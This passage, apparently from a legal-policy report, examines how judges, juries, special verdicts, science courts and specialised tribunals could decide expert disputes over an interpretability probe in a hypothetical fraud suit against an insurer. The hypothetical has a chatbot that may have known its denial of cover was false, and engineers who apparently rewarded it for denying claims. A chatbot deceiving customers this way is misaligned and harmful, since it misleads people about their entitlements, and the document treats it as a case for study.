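Judges and juries can also agree and both be wrong. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated that they would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance, because both favoured conviction in most cases. He also worked out what the agreement rate implies about accuracy. If judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

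agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Without the deadlocked juries, agreement in the newer study was 77%, which gives a p of about 87%. A p of 13% fits the equation equally well, and we can reject it only because we know from outside the study that juries aren't usually wrong.

Even 87% is probably too high, because a judge and jury who hear the same witnesses tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 100 trials both are right 60 times, both are wrong 17 times, and they disagree 23 times. They agree in 77 trials, but if each is right in about half of the disagreements, the jury is right in only about 72.

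Spencer also estimated how much more accurate the judges were than the juries. Two analyses put the gap at 2 and 5 percentage points, with standard errors of 6 and 5 points, so there may have been no difference. An earlier analysis of the burglary and car-theft trials in Kalven and Zeisel's data put the gap at 15 to 17 points. None of these estimates is specific to trials with conflicting experts.

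For technical questions, comparing juries with neutral specialists would be more useful. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) cites studies of medical malpractice in which doctors with no stake in the cases assessed them confidentially. The juries' verdicts generally matched the doctors' assessments.

### What judges understand about science

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors for admitting expert testimony. One factor is falsifiability, which means that a test could show the expert's claim to be wrong. Another is the method's error rate. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, gives the results:

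| Factor | Judges who called it useful | Judges who clearly understood it | Judges who clearly misunderstood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 88% | 6% | 35% |
| Error rate | 91% | 4% | 10% |

One judge took falsifiability to mean checking whether someone had falsified the evidence. Most answers about error rates fell between clear understanding and clear misunderstanding, so the 4% figure doesn't mean 96% of judges were confused. The survey is also 25 years old. Still, the interviewer would have defined "error rate" for any judge who asked, and only one of the 400 did. A judge who is unsure about error rates may not ask how often a probe flags honest mistakes.

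*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges notice flaws in research. State judges read about an expert's psychological study in a sexual harassment case. Only 17% said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal significantly affected their decisions.

Judges with scientific training rated a study with a confound less favourably than judges without it did, but training did not help them notice a missing control group or the possible influence of the experimenter's expectations. A probe that does not separate falsehood from obedience has a confound, so a scientifically trained judge might be an advantage in the insurer case. But federal courts usually assign cases at random, and few federal judges studied science.

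Hans also gave judges and mock jurors the same questions about mitochondrial DNA evidence. According to Dillon, both groups answered between eight and nine of 11 questions correctly on average. Judges did significantly better on two questions and jurors on one. Jurors were also more likely to dismiss a DNA match as irrelevant because other people would match too. These results suggest that judges understand evidence slightly better than jurors, but not that they are better at choosing between experts.

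Judges may have a larger advantage in applying the burden of proof. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express legal standards as probabilities. In civil cases, the law requires a probability above 50%, but the judges required 61% on average and the jurors 77%. If people decided cases this way, a customer who showed a 70% chance that the insurer was reckless would win before a typical judge and lose before a typical jury. But the study included only 25 jurors, and Kalven and Zeisel did not find that civil juries favoured defendants more than judges did.

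A judge who decides the facts can question the experts, reread the transcript and take weeks to think. A jury ordinarily gives no reasons, but Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52 requires the judge to state the findings of fact, so an appeals court could see whether the judge had treated a sign of caution as a sign of falsehood.

But leaving the facts to the judge removes a second check on the evidence. Suppose a judge and a jury each miss a serious flaw in a probe 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 36% of the time. If the judge also decides the facts, a judge who misses the flaw when screening the evidence may well miss it again.

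Jurors who assume that the judge has checked the probe may examine it less carefully. Hans and Saks describe an experiment in which people thought more highly of expert evidence when they believed a judge had screened it.

### What the Seventh Amendment allows

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal "suits at common law", which in practice include most claims for money damages but not requests for orders such as injunctions. The right covers the customer's fraud claim, so either side can insist on a jury.

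In the 1970s, some defendants in very large cases argued for an exception to the right to a jury. They relied on a footnote in *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), in which the Supreme Court listed "the practical abilities and limitations of juries" as the third of three considerations for deciding whether the right applies. Some trial judges took this to mean that they could refuse a jury when a case was too hard for one. *The Right to Trial by Jury in Complex Civil Litigation*, a law review article, calls the resulting exception "unfounded and unwise" and points out that *Ross* itself expanded the right.

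Two federal appeals courts then disagreed about the exception. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected it in *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), also known as *Fabrikant v. Bache & Co*, a case about a failed property developer. Judge Anderson wrote that the challenge struck at the heart of the country's system of justice.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *In Re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980). Two American companies had accused Japanese television makers of an illegal conspiracy and demanded a jury. Fourteen defendants argued that the case was too large and complex for a jury. According to *The Right to Jury Trial in Complex Litigation*, Chief Judge Collins Seitz reasoned that a trial before jurors who could not understand the evidence would violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, so a judge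 could refuse a jury in exceptional cases. The Third Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test, but it ended in summary judgment, without a trial.

The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. The customer would probably sue in California, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit, so the insurer could not avoid a jury by arguing that probes are too complicated. The insurer would probably fail even under the Third Circuit's test, because the customer's case concerns one conversation and a few disputed tests, while the antitrust trial might have lasted a year.

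In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court held that judges rather than juries must interpret patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. The parties disputed the meaning of "inventory" in a patent on a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's. The Court found no clear answer in history about who should decide, so it considered whether judges or juries were better suited to the task. It chose judges because they have experience interpreting documents and because a patent should mean the same thing in every court.

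A judge could not rely on *Markman* to decide what the chatbot represented, because that question concerns a past event, not the meaning of a document. But judges usually interpret written contracts, including insurance policies, unless the meaning depends on disputed outside evidence. The judge could therefore rule before trial that the policy covered the burst pipe, and the jury would not have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was wrong.

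A more recent decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), makes it harder to take a fraud claim away from a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed a $300,000 penalty for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to a jury because the claim resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish. The customer's claim is ordinary fraud between private parties, and she may seek punitive damages, so her right to a jury is at least as strong. *Jarkesy* also limits Congress's power to send such disputes to tribunals staffed by scientists.

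### Trial by consent and separate trials

The simplest way to have a judge decide is for both sides to agree. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 38, a party who does not demand a jury early in the case gives up the right to one. A party who has demanded a jury can withdraw the demand only if the other side consents. The insurer could not rely on a jury waiver in its policy, because California does not enforce waivers signed before a dispute begins.

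The customer may refuse to give up a jury if she expects jurors to sympathise with her. She might agree to let the judge decide what the model represented and the jury decide everything else. She would get a reasoned ruling on the science, and the jury would still judge the insurer's conduct.

Without consent, the judge can hold a separate trial on the technical question under Rule 42, but a jury must still decide it. *Science in the Court* (Hensler 1991) lists separate trials among the reforms that critics of scientific evidence in court had proposed. Dillon notes that in suits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects, some courts held a trial on whether the drug could cause such defects before considering anything else. If the jury in the insurer case first found that the probe had detected only caution, the parties could skip days of testimony about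 whether the model's knowledge counts as the insurer's.

But a separate trial can keep jurors from seeing evidence they need to interpret the probe's result. In the earlier example with planted falsehoods, a flag raised a juror's estimate that the chatbot represented its answer as false from 10% to 33%. Jurors who hear only the technical evidence might start at 10%. If they had also seen emails showing that engineers had rewarded the chatbot for denying cover, they might have started at 30%, and the same flag would have raised their estimate to 66%. The customer would lose without the emails and win with them. The judge should therefore let the jury see any emails that bear on how the chatbot behaved, even if they also make the insurer look bad.

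### A special verdict form for the insurer case

A judge can also keep the whole case before one jury and ask for a special verdict, in which jurors answer specific questions and the judge applies the law to their answers. A general verdict says only who won. To show whether the result depended on the probe, the form could ask:

1. Is it more likely than not that the model represented its denial of cover as false and used that information in producing the denial?
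2. Leaving the probe evidence aside, has the customer shown that the insurer knew the denial was false, or was reckless about whether it was true?
3. Answer this question only if you answered yes to question 1 and did not all answer yes to question 2. Taking all the evidence together, has the customer shown that the insurer knew or was reckless?

The first question combines the two technical findings because the customer's claim needs both. She would still have to prove the other elements of fraud, such as that she relied on the answer.

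| Jury's answers | Who wins on knowledge or recklessness | What a general verdict would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 2 | Customer | She would have won without the probe. |
| Yes to 1, no to 2, yes to 3 | Customer | She won only because of the probe. |
| Yes to 1, no to 2, no to 3 | Insurer | The jury accepted her technical case but did not think it proved the insurer's fault. |
| No to 1, no to 2 | Insurer | The jury rejected both her technical case and her other evidence. |

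The difference between the first two rows matters on appeal. Suppose an appeals court decides the judge should not have admitted the probe. After a general verdict for the customer, the court could not tell whether the jury had relied on the probe, and might order a new trial. If the jury had answered yes to question 2, the verdict could probably stand. Later courts could also see from the form whether a jury had accepted a finding about a model's internals.

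Question 3 prevents an unnecessary deadlock. Suppose all eight jurors accept the technical finding. Four think the emails alone prove recklessness, and the other four are convinced only when they also consider the probe. They cannot agree on question 2, but question 3 lets them record their shared conclusion that the insurer was reckless.

Question 2 is hard to answer honestly because jurors must ignore evidence they have just spent days hearing. Dillon reviews research showing that both jurors and judges are poor at this. A juror who found the probe convincing may read an ambiguous email as proof of recklessness without noticing that the probe influenced them. A yes to question 2 is therefore good but imperfect evidence that the customer would have won without the probe.

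### Specially qualified jurors

Courts could instead keep the jury but choose jurors for their knowledge of the subject. Hans and Saks trace the idea to 1351, when an English court used a jury of cooks and fishmongers to try a man accused of selling bad food. Almost half the American states once had laws allowing special juries in important or difficult cases. Such juries are now rare, partly because the law requires courts to draw jurors from a cross-section of the community.

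A jury of software engineers would probably understand a probe more quickly than most juries. But many of the engineers might work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to join them. Hans and Saks warn that expertise can increase bias on controversial subjects. Selecting jurors for education also changes a jury's mix of sex, race, income and politics, which could affect its decisions on questions such as damages.

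Seating a larger ordinary jury, which federal rules already allow, is a safer way to get some expertise. If work experience in science or mathematics were as common among jurors as it was among the Delaware mock jurors, 88% of twelve-person juries would include at least one person who had it, compared with 65% of six-person juries.

### What ordinary jurors add

A jury's verdict also depends less on one person's prejudice than a judge's decision does. Suppose one person in ten is so sure that machines cannot "know" anything that no evidence about a probe would change their mind. If the same is true of judges, a judge with this view would decide one in ten cases tried without a jury. People with this view would make up at least half of a jury of eight only about 0.5% of the time. However, at least one would sit on 57% of such juries, and in federal court a single holdout can prevent a verdict.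 Having more decision-makers also gives no protection against a prejudice that most people share, such as a general fear of AI.

Jurors are particularly well placed to decide whether the insurer was reckless. Experts can say how often the chatbot gave wrong answers and what it would have cost to check them. But the jury must also decide whether the insurer should have let the chatbot tell people what their insurance covered. That is partly a judgement about how businesses ought to treat customers, in which neither judges nor interpretability researchers have special training.

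Hans and Saks report that Lempert reviewed complex cases and found that juries were effective when the judges supervising them were competent and well organised. A judge who could decide the dispute over the probe well may therefore also be able to help a jury decide it, by narrowing the questions and making the experts explain their tests clearly.

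## Science courts and other specialised tribunals

A court that does not trust jurors or a generalist judge to resolve the dispute over the probe might send it to scientists. The best-known plan is the science court, a tribunal of scientists that would rule on disputed technical facts. Its inventor wanted it to advise governments, and lawyers later adapted the idea for lawsuits. No science court exists, but some existing tribunals share parts of its design.

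### Kantrowitz's proposal

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that governments increasingly faced "mixed decisions", which combined unsettled science with moral and political choices. He distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes Kantrowitz's three remedies: separate the scientific question from the moral and political ones, separate the people who judge from the people who argue, and publish the results. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a standing group of scientists to serve as judges.

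President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, which published a detailed version in 1976. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, uses the example of saccharin, an artificial sweetener suspected of causing cancer. The science court would have handled it roughly as follows:

1. The organisers choose an issue that the government must decide and on which experts dispute the facts.
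2. They appoint a case manager to argue each side, inviting proposals from interested groups and selecting among them much as the government selects contractors.
3. They appoint at least three judges, who are established scientists in neighbouring fields. Nobody who studies saccharin can serve. A referee, also a scientist, runs the hearing with a lawyer's advice.
4. Each case manager submits a list of factual claims, and the judges remove value judgements. "Saccharin causes tumours in rats at this dose" could stay, but "saccharin is unacceptably dangerous" could not.
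5. Each side says which of the other's claims it disputes. The court accepts the rest as fact.
6. At a public hearing, the case managers present evidence on the disputed claims and cross-examine each other.
7. The judges publish the accepted claims, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions that nobody can yet answer. They may suggest research that would help.

The judges would not say whether to ban saccharin. The task force also made only modest claims for the judges' findings. It wrote, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). It hoped to give policymakers a credible technical basis for decisions that could not wait.

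### Why nobody convened one

About 250 people attended a public meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed testing it. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president. The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) that the new White House had other priorities, though it was not hostile. Kantrowitz thought elected officials disliked anything that would limit their freedom to present the facts as they wished.

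The closest attempt came in Minnesota, where Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court in 1977 to resolve a fight over a high-voltage power line. A mediator tried to get the two sides to agree on a procedure but had failed by the spring of 1978. Critics took this as proof that the plan would never work. Kantrowitz replied later that year that the mere threat of a science court had worked elsewhere, by bringing experts together to discuss routine breast x-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagreed, but not once the public had joined the argument.

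Mazur tried the early steps in a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harmed health. Scientists on the two sides had appeared at the same hearings for three years but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked two scientists who warned of harm to list their claims, which their opponents complained were vague and untestable. The two rewrote the list, and most of their opponents thought it much improved. In this and similar trials, Mazur found that the experts disagreed about less than anyone had expected.

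He also noticed that the side losing the policy dispute always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. The insurer would have the same reason as a winning side to refuse. If the jury cannot decide what the model represented, the customer loses on that point, so a procedure that might settle the question can only hurt the insurer.

### The objections and the replies

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that even choosing the important questions involved political judgement. Mazur calls the wider objection a red herring. In his trials, people could ask whether chemicals leaking from Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill, without first deciding what the government should do.

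Mazur's reply answers a different point from Casper's. Two judges could agree on every fact about the insurer's chatbot and still disagree about which one matters. Asking whether the model's activations contained the information that its answer was false favours the customer, while asking whether the model used that information favours the insurer. In a lawsuit, the judge should choose between these questions and can explain the choice by reference to the law of fraud.

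Martin points out that values can also enter through the calculations. When scientists don't know a number, they may have to assume one, and the assumption can determine the answer. He wants them to label every such assumption and show how it affects their certainty. That would work well for a probe. The scientists could report how likely a positive result was to indicate a lie if 10% of the chatbot's wrong answers were lies, and how likely if 50% were.

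Another objection was that scientists who understood a dispute would already have taken sides. The task force proposed using judges from neighbouring fields instead. In a dispute over a probe, these might be statisticians, or neuroscientists who decode brain signals. They would have fewer ties to AI developers, but they would first have to learn how probes fail. The organisers of the national breast-implant panel also excluded anyone who had studied the disputed question, and the panel took about three years.

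The fiercest critics compared the court to Orwell's *1984* and the Church's treatment of Galileo, fearing that an official finding would silence dissent and freeze a field that was still changing. Martin (1977), in *Proposed "Science Court"*, replies that any finding would stand only until new evidence appeared. This is a good answer for government policy, which officials can revise, but a weaker one for lawsuits, because a party that loses in federal court generally has at most a year to reopen the judgment based on newly discovered evidence. If a tribunal had relied on one of the early lie-detecting probes, and researchers had shown two years later that it could not distinguish obedience from truth, the losing party would probably have had no remedy.

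Some critics also thought cross-examination was a poor way to find scientific truth. Martin defends it because it forces opponents to answer each other, whereas two scholarly articles can reach opposite conclusions without addressing each other's arguments. But it can be slow. Field recalls a US government hearing with trial-like procedures on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. The hearing lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

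Mazur eventually concluded that a science court did not need judges. In his trials, the claims that remained in dispute were always impossible to settle with the available data, and judges could only have confirmed this. He proposed keeping a referee and publishing two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts. Field objects that the side favoured by the status quo won't bargain seriously unless someone has the power to rule against it.

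In a lawsuit, the judge already has that power, and the burden of proof determines who loses if a question has no answer. Mazur's reduced version is therefore very close to the joint statement that a judge can order from the parties' experts. The joint statement gives the insurer case the most useful product of a science court without requiring a new institution.

### What the public thinks of a science court

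Legal scholars took up the idea in the 1980s. William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested either juries of college graduates or panels of expert judges for complex cases, and Troyen Brennan proposed a panel for disputes about hazardous substances. Jurs proposed a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction. None of these plans attracted as much support as Kantrowitz's had.

In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) argues that the science court's designers considered accuracy but neglected legitimacy, which depends on whether people feel a court has heard them and treated them fairly. He tested this with online volunteers, who imagined themselves as possible litigants and read about a patient suing over a blood-pressure drug that had allegedly made her ill.

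In the first experiment, 142 people each read about one of two procedures. In the adversarial version, each side hired its own expert and could cross-examine the other's. In the inquisitorial version, the court appointed one expert and nobody could cross-examine. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the inquisitorial procedure higher for accuracy (5.09 against 4.23) but lower for legitimacy (3.82 against 4.77). Another 55 people showed the same pattern when they read about a criminal case over a dog bite, and so did 241 people in a second experiment with the drug case.

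Sevier therefore designed a science court that combined the two systems. It would have judges with scientific knowledge, experts whom the court chose from an approved pool, cross-examination by both sides, and a jury. He then had 280 people each read about one of four procedures:

| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court chooses the expert, and both sides cross-examine | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
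| Court chooses the expert, with no cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| Each side chooses its expert from an approved pool | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Each side chooses any expert | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |

The combined procedure did best on every measure. Sevier measured only what people expected of it, so the results don't show that it would reach more correct verdicts. His participants also had nothing at stake, and a customer who had just lost because of the court's expert might rate the procedure much lower.

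Sevier may also have counted the same participants twice, in which case the four experiments provide less evidence than they appear to. For the two procedures that also appeared in the first experiment, the averages are within 0.01 of the earlier ones and the standard deviations are identical. Results from separate groups of people would be very unlikely to match so closely.

The winning group read a description of a court-appointed expert and cross-examination, which a federal judge can already provide under Rule 706. The experiment did not test whether people wanted scientifically trained judges or a separate court, so it is better evidence for appointing a neutral expert in an ordinary court than for building a science court. Rule 706 differs in letting the parties keep their own experts as well, and Sevier did not test that combination.

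### The American vaccine programme

The US vaccine injury programme is a closer comparison for science courts than the successful specialised courts their supporters often point to, such as Delaware's Court of Chancery for business disputes and the federal bankruptcy courts. The programme regularly decides whether a vaccine caused an illness, while the judges in those courts specialise mainly in a branch of law.

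Congress created the vaccine injury compensation programme in 1986. People who believe that a vaccine injured them can claim from a government fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. Eight officials called special masters decide the claims without a jury. Unlike the special masters whom judges appoint under Rule 53, they hold standing positions and hear vaccine cases full time. They are lawyers, so they learn the science from one case after another. A claimant can reject the result and sue in an ordinary court, within limits that Congress set.

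The programme's hardest test began in 2002, when families started filing claims that vaccines had caused autism. They eventually filed more than 5,000. The special masters chose test cases for two theories. The first was that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and the second was that thimerosal alone caused it. Three special masters each heard one case on each theory. They rejected all three claims on the first theory in 2009 and all three on the second in 2010, and the families who appealed lost.

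Later research supports the special masters' conclusions. For example, a 2019 study of more than 650,000 Danish children found no higher risk of autism among those given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Repeated exposure to a subject may therefore be enough for lawyers to judge it well, at least when large studies agree. Three special masters also considered the same theory separately, a safeguard that a single science court would lack.

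That safeguard matters when one decision affects thousands of people. If separate juries were each right 75% of the time, they would make about 1,250 mistakes in 5,000 cases. A single panel with a 90% chance of being right would make 500 mistakes on average, but because one ruling would decide every case, it would get them all right or all wrong. The autism rulings did not formally bind the other families, who could still offer new evidence, but in practice the rulings ended most of the claims.

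The programme was much slower than Congress intended. The law aims for a decision within 240 days, but the first autism rulings took more than six years, partly because the families wanted time to gather evidence. Although the rulings were right, many parents who had already made up their minds continued to blame vaccines. In July 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the programme broken and promised to fix it.

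### Patent judges in America and Europe

In 2011 Congress began a ten-year experiment with a milder kind of specialisation. Judges in 14 federal districts could volunteer to hear more patent cases. The courts still assigned each new case at random, but a judge who had not volunteered could pass a patent case to one who had. The volunteers needed no scientific training, and the parties kept their right to a jury. Congress hoped experience would make these judges faster and that appeals courts would reverse them less often.

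The Federal Judicial Center's five-year evaluation, published in 2016, found no clear overall advantage in speed or in results on appeal. The comparison was difficult because most patent cases settle, few are appealed, and one busy Texas district accounted for a large share of the filings. The programme ended in 2021, and Congress did not make it permanent.

Specialisation can damage a court's legitimacy, as it did elsewhere in Texas. Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer who became the only federal judge in Waco, openly encouraged companies to file patent suits there. By 2021 he was receiving roughly a quarter of all new patent cases in the country. The district's chief judge ended this in 2022 by ordering that the cases be divided randomly among a group of judges. An AI court that plaintiffs could choose would face the same suspicion if its judges became known for trusting probes.

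Europe went further with the Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and now covers 18 countries. Technically qualified judges sit alongside legally qualified ones and vote on the decision, and there is no jury. The technical judges need a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology. The court draws them from a pool, so a chemist can sit in a drug case and an electrical engineer in a telephone case.

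The court aims to hold the main hearing within about a year, and it has often come close. In June 2023 Sanofi asked it to revoke an Amgen patent on cholesterol-lowering antibodies, and a panel that included a technical judge did so in July 2024. In November 2025 the court's appeal judges, two of them technically qualified, reversed the decision and upheld the patent. The two panels disagreed about whether the invention would have been obvious to specialists. Panels with technically trained judges can evidently still disagree about what the evidence means, as the experts in the insurer case do.

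Many of the technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, so the court has to watch for conflicts of interest. An AI tribunal would find this harder, because there are so few independent specialists in model internals.

### A court for AI

Proposals for an AI court are still preliminary. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* describes three possible forms. The first is a federal agency with its own judges, like the commission that hears disputes over workplace safety, though AI may be too broad a subject for such an agency. The second is an expert forum that the parties agree to use. In the third, ordinary courts would send technical questions to a specialised tribunal for a non-binding answer.

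The constitutional right to a jury would be an obstacle if the agency decided fraud claims between private parties. The consent-based forum avoids that problem, but the insurer has little reason to agree to it, which is the difficulty Mazur described. Companies could secure agreement in advance by putting an arbitration clause in their contracts. JAMS, a private arbitration provider, published rules for AI disputes in 2024 that allow experts to inspect a model in a secure setting. Arbitration could give the customer access to the model sooner than a court would, but she might reasonably distrust a forum that the insurer chose before the dispute began.

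(The American Arbitration Association's "AI arbitrator", introduced in November 2025 for some construction disputes, is a different idea. It uses AI to help decide cases, whatever they are about.)

Sending questions to a tribunal looks the most practical of the three, and it answers some of the old objections. The judge would choose the question, so the scientists would not be making the legal judgement. A non-binding answer is also less likely to fix the science at one point in time, particularly if it is dated and specifies the model and method it covers.

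But the court would still have to decide how to use the answer. If the jury hears it, the scientists are in effect court-appointed experts. If only the judge sees it, they are technical advisors. Either way, the parties need the same safeguards as before. A standing tribunal could still save time, because its members would already have been checked for conflicts and would know how to test a model. A list of approved experts would provide much the same benefit at a lower cost.

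A permanent court would probably also have too little to do. No known trial has yet depended on evidence from a model's internals. If 2,000 AI lawsuits a year reached the federal courts, one in ten got as far as a hearing on expert evidence, and one in twenty of those depended on what a model represented, the court would receive ten cases a year. The vaccine programme's eight special masters have received more than 1,000 claims in some recent years, which is how lawyers without scientific training became experienced in the subject. An AI court's judges would learn far less from ten cases a year, each about a different model.

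A single faulty chatbot could lead to thousands of legal claims at once, but a temporary panel like the one in the breast-implant litigation could handle them. The panel would disband afterwards, so no specialised court would have to stay open between such disputes.

The science may not be ready either. The special masters in the autism cases could consult large studies that agreed with each other, but specialists in interpretability still get opposite results from defensible methods. The verdict of an AI court could therefore depend on which specialists became judges. As the methods improve, the parties' experts should agree more easily, and the need for a special court may shrink.

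Mazur thought universities were the best place for science courts, because students and researchers would learn from them even if governments took no notice. A university could now hold a trial run at little cost, in which scientists from neighbouring fields judge disputes about models with planted falsehoods or honest errors. After enough hearings, researchers could compare the verdicts with what was planted and measure how often the court was correct, which nobody could do in the 1970s.
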